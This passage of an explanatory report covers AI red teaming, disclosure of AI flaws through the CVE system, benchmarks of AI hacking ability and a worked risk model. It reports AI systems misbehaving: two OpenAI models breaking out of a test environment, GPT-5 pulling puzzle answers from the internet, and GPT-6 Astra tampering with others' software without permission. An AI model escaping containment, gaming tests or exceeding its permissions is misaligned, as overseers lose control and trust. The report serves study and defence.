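Sinha and colleagues accept part of this. They advise security teams to bring in psychologists when testing for psychological harm, and chemists or virologists when testing for help with weapons. They acknowledge that a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend fits poorly into existing threat models, because the software itself becomes the adversary. In 2025 they thought such systems posed very little risk. That judgement seems too optimistic now that two OpenAI models have broken out of a test environment, in July 2026.

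Several of these researchers work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs one of the main centres for coordinating reports of software flaws, so they have a professional interest in keeping the work with existing institutions. Their argument is still convincing for prompt injection and the pickle file, where the damage happens through ordinary software. It is weaker for the case of the teenager, because security institutions could receive that report and pass it on but have no special ability to judge it.

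### What red teams do, and what AI red teams lack

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, American planners used blue for the United States and red for the Soviet Union. By the 1980s the National Security Agency was using red teams to test classified computer systems. In 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest public AI red teaming exercise.

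A computer-security red team normally begins by agreeing rules of engagement with the organisation it will attack. These rules specify what the team may touch, which kind of attacker it should imitate, when it must stop and who will receive the results. The team then looks for ways in, combines the weaknesses it finds, and reports what a real attacker could have achieved. The organisation promises not to prosecute the team and to act on its findings.

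AI red teaming often means trying many prompts to see whether a model will produce forbidden output, which is narrower than traditional red teaming. Sinha and colleagues compared the two by reviewing 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on traditional red teaming. The AI papers did not report agreeing on terms beforehand, scanning for weaknesses or exploiting the ordinary software around the model. None of the traditional papers described a team exploiting an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do privately, but the comparison suggests that each group was leaving out the work the other knew best.

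Without a detailed threat model, an AI red team can spend weeks on an attack that no sensible attacker would use. Sinha and colleagues mention the criticism that researchers studying *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) count successes without checking whether the same information was available through a web search. A team that started with a particular criminal and what that criminal could already do would notice the problem sooner.

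AI red teams have also lacked agreed rules for disclosure. Many developers' terms of use did not protect researchers who tested in good faith, and researchers often published without following the usual procedures. Even proper disclosure could fail to reach everyone affected. In one case that Sinha and colleagues describe, researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had the same one.

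Traditional cybersecurity teams can also use mature, shared tools such as Metasploit, a collection of exploits and supporting programs. These tools find common weaknesses quickly, leaving the teams more time to look for unusual ones. In 2025, most open-source tools for testing AI were still research code that nobody regularly maintained. They focused on the model, so they tended to perpetuate the existing neglect of the rest of the system.

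Majumdar and colleagues consider this neglect of the whole system the main failing. They want red teams to start before anything is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and to continue until the system is retired and someone has to decide what happens to the stored data. A team that receives a finished model can find its bad answers, but it is too late to question the decision to connect the model to a payments system. Many teams also work mostly in English and will miss failures in other languages.

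Reviewing a project's purpose, the quality of its data and its effects on society is a lot to ask of a red team. Those tasks make up nearly all of management's work, and a group responsible for all of them may do them poorly. Majumdar and colleagues themselves caution that cybersecurity practices may not transfer fully to probabilistic systems. A sensible compromise is to have the red team attack the complete system as customers will use it, and to give the wider questions to people with the authority to cancel the project.

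### What a thousand clean tests prove

Developers also run large numbers of automated tests, but passing them all does not show that a model's failure rate is zero. Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 requests drawn at random from those its customers make, and the model handles every one correctly. A model that failed once in every thousand requests on average would still have about a 37 per cent chance of achieving that result.

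To find a reasonable upper limit, let *p* be the probability that the model fails on a random request. The probability that it passes one test is 1 − *p*, and the probability that it passes 1,000 independent tests is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual convention is to look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

Solving this gives *p* ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of such trials, so statisticians call 0.3 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately this bound. To lower it to one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure.

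Whether 0.3 per cent is good enough depends on how people use the system. For a service that answers a million requests a day, the result is compatible with up to 3,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the testers recognise every failure, and that the model stays the same afterwards. If the supplier updates the model, the bound may no longer apply.

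The bound does not hold for attackers, because they do not choose their requests at random. If a model fails on exactly one of a billion possible requests, a thousand random tests have a one-in-a-million chance of including it. The model will almost certainly pass, and the bound of 0.3 per cent will be correct, with the true failure rate far below it. But an attacker who discovers that request can send it repeatedly and succeed every time. The company measured how often ordinary customers would run into a failure, but learned almost nothing about how hard the failure is to find on purpose.

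Real attackers have better methods than guessing. They can adjust a request that nearly worked, or start from an exploit developed on another model, which may also work on the target. If the model has been poisoned, the attacker may already know the trigger.

A red team's report should describe the effort as well as the result. A buyer can learn far more about attackers from "Four experienced people with full access to the system tried for three weeks and found two ways in" than from "the model passed 99.9 per cent of tests", although a more talented team might still do better. Random testing is still the better way to estimate how often a system fails by accident, for example by producing bad summaries in a particular language. Anyone relying on a certificate or audit should ask whether it is based on red teaming or random testing.

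### Reporting a flaw

Someone who finds a serious flaw has to decide whom to tell. If they publish it at once, criminals can use it before a repair is available, but if they tell only the supplier, the supplier may do nothing. The usual compromise is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, the supplier confirms and repairs it, and the details are published after an agreed delay. When a flaw affects many suppliers, a coordination centre can contact them all and help them agree on a publication date.

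The disclosure of security flaws by outsiders was controversial at first. American civilian agencies must now have a disclosure policy, and European Union law requires critical infrastructure operators and software manufacturers to have disclosure processes. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders has led companies to release fixes much sooner.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw a unique number and a short record, so that a supplier's warning, a scanning program and a customer's repair list can all refer to the same flaw. The number does not indicate how urgent the flaw is. MITRE runs the programme, the US cybersecurity agency CISA oversees it, and more than 530 companies and other bodies can issue numbers.

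The existing system for reporting and repairing software flaws can already handle some AI flaws. A record republished by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. An outside researcher reported it through GitLab's reward scheme. The record lists the affected versions, so an administrator running version 17.7.3 can see that it has the flaw and that 17.7.4 is not listed as affected. This works because the flaw belongs to a particular product with numbered versions, even though there is no general fix for prompt injection.

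The benefit of assigning a CVE number to a model is much less clear. NVIDIA argues that a number is useful only if it helps people identify and repair a particular fault, and that recording a model as open to jailbreaks adds nothing because all models are. It accepts that deliberately poisoned models may be an exception, because users could identify the affected weights and stop using them. NVIDIA supplies both models and the software that runs them, so it has an interest in which products are blamed, but the CVE Program's working group has reached a similar view. According to the programme's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group had drafted guidance on numbering AI flaws by October 2025 and emphasised that most problems arise in applications.

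Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unpatchable weakness as a class and giving particular instances of it their own numbers. Software security already has a list of weakness types alongside its list of individual flaws. A researcher at the security company Praetorian submitted an entry for prompt injection in June 2024, and it was later added to the list of types (CIRCL, 2024). The GitLab flaw is an example of this type.

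Deciding how to disclose a flaw is harder when it may never be repaired. The usual delay before disclosure gives the supplier time to finish a repair. When no repair is coming, the delay helps only if people use it to reduce the damage, for example by removing an assistant's access to a tool. Sinha and colleagues think disclosure in these cases may need longer delays and involve more parties, particularly for models with published weights. But the flaw is harder to keep secret when more people know about it, and someone else may find it during the delay.

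### Proposals for AI, and what exists in 2026

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five different forms. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper also led by Longpre, proposed a remedy that Majumdar and colleagues summarise and endorse. Researchers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would give them a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would use subscriptions to pass each report to everyone it might concern. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to reports tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

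In a 2026 survey, Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Some systems accepted only security vulnerabilities, and others only incidents that had already happened. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Few of the systems gave any guidance about sexual images of children, although saving them as evidence of a flaw may be a crime.

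To improve on this, they built FLARE-AI, a single form that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. Early questions cover whether harm has already occurred and whether someone could exploit the flaw deliberately, and the answers determine which questions follow. This offers a practical way round the subset dispute, because people can report a security bug or a harmful conversation on the same form, and each can go to different specialists. The system does not keep the reports itself, which avoids creating a store of unrepaired flaws that someone could steal. By June 2026, several organisations had committed to receiving reports from it. Its use is voluntary, and it is still unknown whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

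Reporting channels for AI flaws exist, and the major developers pay rewards for some kinds of flaw. The 2025 proposal also envisaged passing reports on to other affected developers, but nobody has to do this.

The larger change in 2026 has come from AI systems finding flaws in ordinary software. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly three and a half times the highest monthly count before Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos model. Jerry Gamblin, an engineer who tracks the figures, forecast about 70,000 new CVE records for 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

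In August, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that the CVE programme had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in certain software. The authority covers other suppliers' products, not weaknesses in the companies' own models. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which runs for six months before a review, a person must validate each finding, and the company must contact the supplier before publishing. If the supplier has no numbering authority and no other authority acts within 72 hours, the AI company may issue the number and publish the record. That deadline is tight for a large firm, and a volunteer who maintains a free program at weekends could easily miss it.

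Volunteers are under particular strain. The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on 30 July at which participants described duplicate reports, invented evidence and long, polished accounts of flaws that did not exist. Many said checking reports and deciding which mattered had become the main bottleneck. Anthropic has since begun sending unreviewed, model-generated reports to open-source projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). These projects hear about real flaws sooner, but they must also weed out the false reports.

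Experts disagree about whether the CVE programme will cope. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on vulnerability response, told a conference in August that it "will find a way to scale", while Katie Noble, a member of its board, said she did not think it could keep up. The US government has also started Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating work on vulnerabilities. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle might help organisations decide what to repair first.

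Gamblin told the July forum that talk of a catastrophe was mistaken, because only a small fraction of published flaws ever need urgent action. That reassures only organisations that can identify those flaws. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One described a different approach, in which engineers repair more flaws and spend less time debating whether each one is exploitable, because the debate can take longer than the repair. According to the CVE Program's notes of the forum, about 80 per cent of the AI-generated repairs under discussion needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them. A bank with its own engineers and frequent software releases can work this way, but many of the open-source projects that such companies depend on cannot. Several speakers wanted the companies to send those projects finished repairs along with the bug reports.

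## Measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems

The surge of bug reports in 2026 is good evidence that AI models can find flaws, but report counts are a poor way to compare models because they also depend on how many people use each model, which programs they examine and how much they spend. To judge a particular model, testers give it a fixed task and record how far it gets. The tasks range from exam questions to attacks on working networks. More realistic tests cost more to set up, and their results are harder to compare.

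### Questions and puzzles

The quickest test is a set of questions. A tester might ask which command lists the open connections on a computer, or which line of a short program lets a stranger read private files. Software can mark thousands of answers in minutes. A poor score is a good sign that a model lacks basic knowledge, but a high score is only weak evidence that it can use such knowledge to attack a system.

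In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to carry out an attack. The tester hides a string of characters, the "flag", in a place such as a protected file on a badly written website, where the model can reach it only by exploiting a weakness. Marking is still automatic because the model either submits the right string or doesn't. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level puzzles used by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

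These puzzles are much easier than real attacks in one respect, which is that the model knows there is a weakness to find. The automatic marking can also go wrong. Cybench is a public set of 40 puzzles, and people have posted solutions to some of them online. CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, examined transcripts of models attempting them. It found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 got the answer from the internet and one in which an older OpenAI model did. A tester who looked only at the flags would have counted all four as successful hacks. (CAISI originally stood for Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

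Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists a score of 96.3 per cent for GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's professional-level puzzles, where a puzzle counts as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model with a one-in-five chance on each attempt would solve a puzzle within 12 attempts about 93 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93. This measure is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed. If the first failed attempt would alert the victim, the success rate of a single attempt matters more.

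When models solve nearly every puzzle in a test, the test no longer shows which model is stronger. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months".

### Real flaws in real software

Testers can make the task harder by using software that people actually run. Many such tests are based on published flaws, so the model may remember some of the answer from its training, though it still has to build a working exploit. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the public benchmark ExploitBench. OpenAI also reported that the model had found exploitable *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the people who could repair them) in browser and operating system targets.

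Finding a zero-day is better evidence of ability because the model cannot have memorised it. But as the security company Irregular points out in *FrontierCyber*, searching the world's software for new flaws is not a repeatable test. The results depend on the choice of program, the tools, the operator and luck, and nobody can reuse a flaw in the test once it is public. Finding a flaw also does not guarantee a successful attack, because the faulty code may be switched off in the version people use, or an attacker may have no way to reach it.

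Irregular introduced its FrontierCyber benchmark in June 2026 to test models on real targets under repeatable conditions. Each challenge fixes the system under attack, the goal, and the model's starting position, tools and budget. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. In one challenge, the model starts inside an ordinary phone app with no special permissions and has to steal a file from the Downloads folder. Models approached this much as a human researcher would, by listing the phone's components that could read the file, examining their code, and looking for one they could trick into fetching it, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. In another challenge, the model could attack the phone only by text message, and one model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant.

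The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is, or even whether a solution exists. Irregular therefore predicts the difficulty from features such as the programming language, how thoroughly other people have already searched the code, and how many steps an attack would probably need. It rates each challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite, and checks these ratings against how models perform. It also looks for partial success. For example, a web browser should not be able to see which other apps are on a phone, so the testers install an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the phone's protections, even if it never reaches the goal.

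Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on Easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on Medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. The difficulty labels look unreliable, since GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Irregular accepts that a single prediction of difficulty can be wrong and recommends reading the results across the whole set. It also warns against comparing a model tested in June with one tested in September, because a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September.

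### Simulated company networks

A criminal who wants a company's files usually has to get through several machines, collecting passwords and permissions along the way. To test whether an AI model can do this, evaluators build a *cyber range*, a simulated network of computers, accounts and data. AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents a company with four subnetworks and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

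In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a month later a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control network that no model had finished before.

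Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 per cent. The change from three to six could therefore be due to chance, and the Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress.

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use, and this limit also affects its score. On Cooling Tower, Doroshenko's figures show Claude Opus 4.6 completing an average of 0.1 of the seven steps with 10 million tokens and 1.4 steps with 100 million. A low score may mean only that the tester set the limit too low, so a success rate reported without the token limit is hard to use.

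An average can also hide an occasional success. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who could try seven times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

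AISI acknowledges that these ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The ranges therefore don't test whether a model can avoid detection. This limitation matters less for a small firm with nobody watching its network at night, which is fairly similar to the range, than for a bank with a security team on duty.

The most realistic test is an authorised attack on a working system whose defenders are trying to stop it. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by Britain's technology department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes trials of frontier models in government cyber defence. The two bodies wrote that testing in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of real-world use. But live tests are hard to repeat because the owner fixes whatever the testers find, and owners rarely publish the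 results. Live tests are also risky, because a model may go beyond the agreed target. AISI has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent even in a routine laboratory test.

### What human experts contribute

Even when marking is automatic, people with hacking experience have to design these tests, because they know which mistakes companies really make and which would appear only in a puzzle. They also grade failed attempts, since a model that found a new flaw but ran out of time is more worrying than one that spent the whole attempt guessing passwords, though neither captured the flag. Irregular uses an AI system to help sort transcripts, but calibrates it against experts' grades.

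The time human experts need for a task also provides a unit of measurement. A minister who hasn't seen the tasks learns little from hearing that a model solved 70 per cent of them, so evaluators work out how long each task would take an expert, and then how long tasks can get before the model becomes unreliable. This length is the model's *time horizon*.

To calculate it, evaluators first give each task a human time, either by timing experts or by asking them for an estimate. The model then attempts every task, and the evaluators fit a curve to its successes and failures. A common choice is

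ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*H* / *t*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, *H* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* describes how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. Suppose the fit gives *H* = 4 hours, and the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles (*b* ≈ 0.69):

| Time a human expert needs | Odds of the model succeeding | Chance of success |
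|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

This model has a time horizon of four hours at 50 per cent reliability and one hour at 80 per cent, from the same data. Anyone quoting a time horizon should therefore give the reliability. AISI looks for 80 per cent, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a task in five minutes or take all day, because the horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

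The human times are the weakest part of the calculation. An expert who has never seen a system may need ten hours for something its administrator could do in one. Some experts give up, and if the evaluators leave them out, a hard task looks shorter than it is. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon doubles, but the rate of growth stays the same. The trend is wrong only if the errors are uneven, for example if people overestimate long tasks more than short ones. This is a real risk because long tasks are the most expensive to time.

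In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Models would handle tasks nearly three times as long after a year at the first rate, and almost six times as long at the second. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, although it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare them with older ones. That is a quarter of the smaller Cooling Tower budget, so the figures may understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

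AISI calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance", because models struggle with some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard. An adviser can use time horizons to judge how fast models are improving, but not to conclude that a model with a four-hour horizon can't do a particular eight-hour task.

### The results of autumn 2026

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges. It built the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike the older ranges, it has no route that the builders deliberately left open, and it follows many recommended defensive practices.

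AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both models solved the range in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

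Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, by the same reasoning as for a thousand clean tests. The difference between 78 and 100 per cent hardly matters to a defender, who would be in serious trouble at either rate. It matters more that the result counts only "runs that finished", because the reason any others stopped affects how they should be scored. Testers can fairly leave out a run that stopped because a computer crashed, but they should count a run as a failure if it stopped because the model had used up its budget.

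Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the main reservations about the result. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result does not show that anyone with the public version can break into a real company. Switching off the safeguards was still the right way to measure the model's ability, since someone who stole the weights could remove them too. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. At the median speed, an attack that began when the staff left at 6 p.m. would finish at about 9:30 the next morning. A company with a night shift would have had many hours to notice it, but one without might not find out until the morning.

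A model that succeeds on Zero Energy can also fail on other targets. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run there, yet it solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges and missed more than a third of the Easy ones. Even a well-built company network contains many accounts, settings and connections that an attacker can combine, while a modern phone or a heavily examined piece of software may offer far fewer openings.

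OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework, and AISI said its results support that rating. This confirmation is useful because a system card is a developer's report on its own product. AISI's report of 1 December covered only OpenAI's models, so it does not show how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4.

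AISI also estimated in July that models with published weights trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. For a model like Kimi, testing without safeguards is close to normal use, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

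In all these tests, the model is told to attack. AISI separately tests whether models would attack without being told to. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered with software that other people rely on, without permission, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

### What did Claude Mythos do to classified systems?

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Claude Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and that it took hours rather than the weeks one might have expected. Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. *The Economist* quoted the remark, and social media users turned it into a report that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

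According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, the remark quoted in the *Economist* referred to an internal exercise, not an outside intrusion. Red teams had used Mythos to look for weaknesses. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos "alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and regretted not adding caveats.

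On 23 June, the Associated Press published a stronger source, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). In it, an unnamed US official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested highly sensitive government systems. The official said the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Warner's "broke into" implies working exploits, while the official confirmed only that the model found weaknesses. The official's account is more specific and comes from someone answering a reporter's questions about the test, but the official is anonymous, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

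A specialist would need several more facts before using either account. The most important is probably what access the model had at the start. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so the testers may well have placed the model inside one, perhaps with a user's account or the source code of the programs running there. That would be a reasonable way to look for flaws, but it would skip much of the work that a foreign spy has to do. The specialist would also ask whether defenders were on duty and free to respond, and how much the human red team did, since experts who choose the targets and help the model when it gets stuck are responsible for part of the result. To interpret "almost all" and "hours", the specialist would need to know how many systems were tested and how long the same team would have taken without Mythos.

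AISI's results are a rough check on the literal claim. In May, the newer Mythos Preview still failed four times in ten on a small, weakly defended network, so it would be surprising if a similar model could break into nearly every classified system by itself a few weeks later. The claim is easier to believe if the model had skilled people directing it, generous access and a larger budget. The Zero Energy results make it more plausible that a model could do such things alone by December, but they come from different models and are not evidence about what happened in June.

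People in the industry also had doubts. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a letter saying that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good at these tasks", the Associated Press reported. The signatories had a reason to play down the danger, since they were asking the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models and many of them regularly use AI for security work. Warner, who was arguing for compulsory testing before release, had a reason to choose a striking example. The letter also addresses a different point from his. If other models are as good as Mythos, the weaknesses in classified systems are more urgent to repair.

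An official who is briefing a minister could safely write that US agencies used Mythos in an authorised test to find weaknesses in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official should add that the agencies have not published how many of those weaknesses the model exploited, where it started or how much help it had.

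## From hacking ability to expected harm

Even with a complete account of what Mythos did to classified systems, a minister could not estimate how much damage to expect from criminals with similar models. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a simulated company network for about $168. The number of real companies that lose money to such attacks also depends on how many people can get a model without safeguards, whether they would earn more from an ordinary email scam, whether anyone is watching the network at night, and how fast companies patch their software.

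Risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will cause harm and how severe that harm will be. According to *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), a paper from the technology company Cisco, a capability test identifies the hazard but only partly shows how often it will cause harm. The rest of the assessment requires evidence about attackers and victims.

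### A calculation with invented figures

The basic estimate multiplies three numbers:

yearly loss = attempts per year × chance of success × average loss per success

Suppose that criminals attempt 200 cyberattacks a year on a country's hospitals, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $5 million. These figures are invented.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Successful attacks | Yearly loss |
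|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 2% | 4 | $20 million |
| Attackers use AI | 600 | 3% | 18 | $90 million |
| Attackers use AI, hospitals patch faster | 600 | 1% | 6 | $30 million |

Most of the increase from $20 million to $90 million comes from the greater number of attempts. Tripling the attempts alone would raise the loss to $60 million, while the higher success rate alone would raise it only to $30 million. This is a problem for anyone relying on test scores, because a test of hacking ability mainly provides evidence about the success rate. Faster patching saves the hospitals $60 million a year, but their losses are still higher than before AI. To get back to $20 million, they would have to cut the success rate to about 0.67 per cent.

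The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the loss. The input that could change most therefore matters most, and an analyst should worry most about the one with the weakest evidence.

The number of attempts is the number of attackers multiplied by how often each one tries. The 200 attempts might come from 20 gangs that each try ten times. AI could triple the total by making the same gangs faster or by bringing in 40 new ones. Arresting the original gangs would help a great deal in the first case and less in the second. Cost is one reason to expect newcomers. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, warns that costs may favour attackers and mentions figures as low as $50 to $100 per attack. Less skilled criminals can easily afford that, but an attack still requires someone who wants to carry it out.

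The chance of success can also be broken down into steps. Suppose an attacker has to get into the hospital's network (80 per cent), take over an administrator's account (50 per cent), reach the main servers (50 per cent) and lock the files before anyone intervenes (10 per cent), with each figure assuming that the earlier steps worked. Multiplying these gives the 2 per cent in the table. If AI made the first step certain to work, the total would rise only to 2.5 per cent. If AI raised the last step from 10 to 15 per cent, the total would rise to 3 per cent, and making that step certain would in principle raise it to 20. A modest improvement on the hardest step is therefore more worrying than a perfect score on an easy one.

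The average loss may be the least reliable number. If one successful attack in a hundred costs $500 million instead of $5 million, the average nearly doubles, to $9.95 million. At four successes a year, there is about a two-in-three chance that ten years of records would include no such loss. At 18 successes a year, such a loss would happen every five or six years on average.

### SaferAI's estimates

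In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to do this calculation with real evidence. The study, from SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks, covers nine kinds of attack. They range from invoice tampering by an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to operations by a leading state's spies. For each kind, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage.

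To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what intruders do. Its 14 categories include gaining initial access and moving between machines. They then used police reports, security companies' data and past cases to estimate each number for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.

The harder job was to estimate how those numbers would change with an AI system's test score. Murray and colleagues used two sets of tasks, the Cybench puzzles and BountyBench, which contains 40 real flaws that companies had paid rewards for. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts, in effect, how many gangs would attempt the attack and how likely each step would be to work if an AI system could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

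Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part. They considered a ransomware gang of about ten people that breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees, copies and locks its files, and demands about $100,000. For each quantity, every expert named the most likely figure, set an upper and a lower limit around it, and stated how sure they were that the limits were wide enough. They discussed their differences in a workshop and then estimated again. This is a version of the *Delphi method*, which aims to let experts learn from one another without simply following the most senior person. A computer then drew thousands of random combinations of values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the yearly loss.

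One scenario required up to 50 estimates from each expert, so Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts for the other eight scenarios. A human specialist checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The estimate for amateur invoice fraud rose most, because AI helps attackers write personalised emails and research victims. The estimates rose again for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both tests. No single input explained the increases across all scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts predicted that fear of the police and a shortage of equipment would limit how often each attacker tried.

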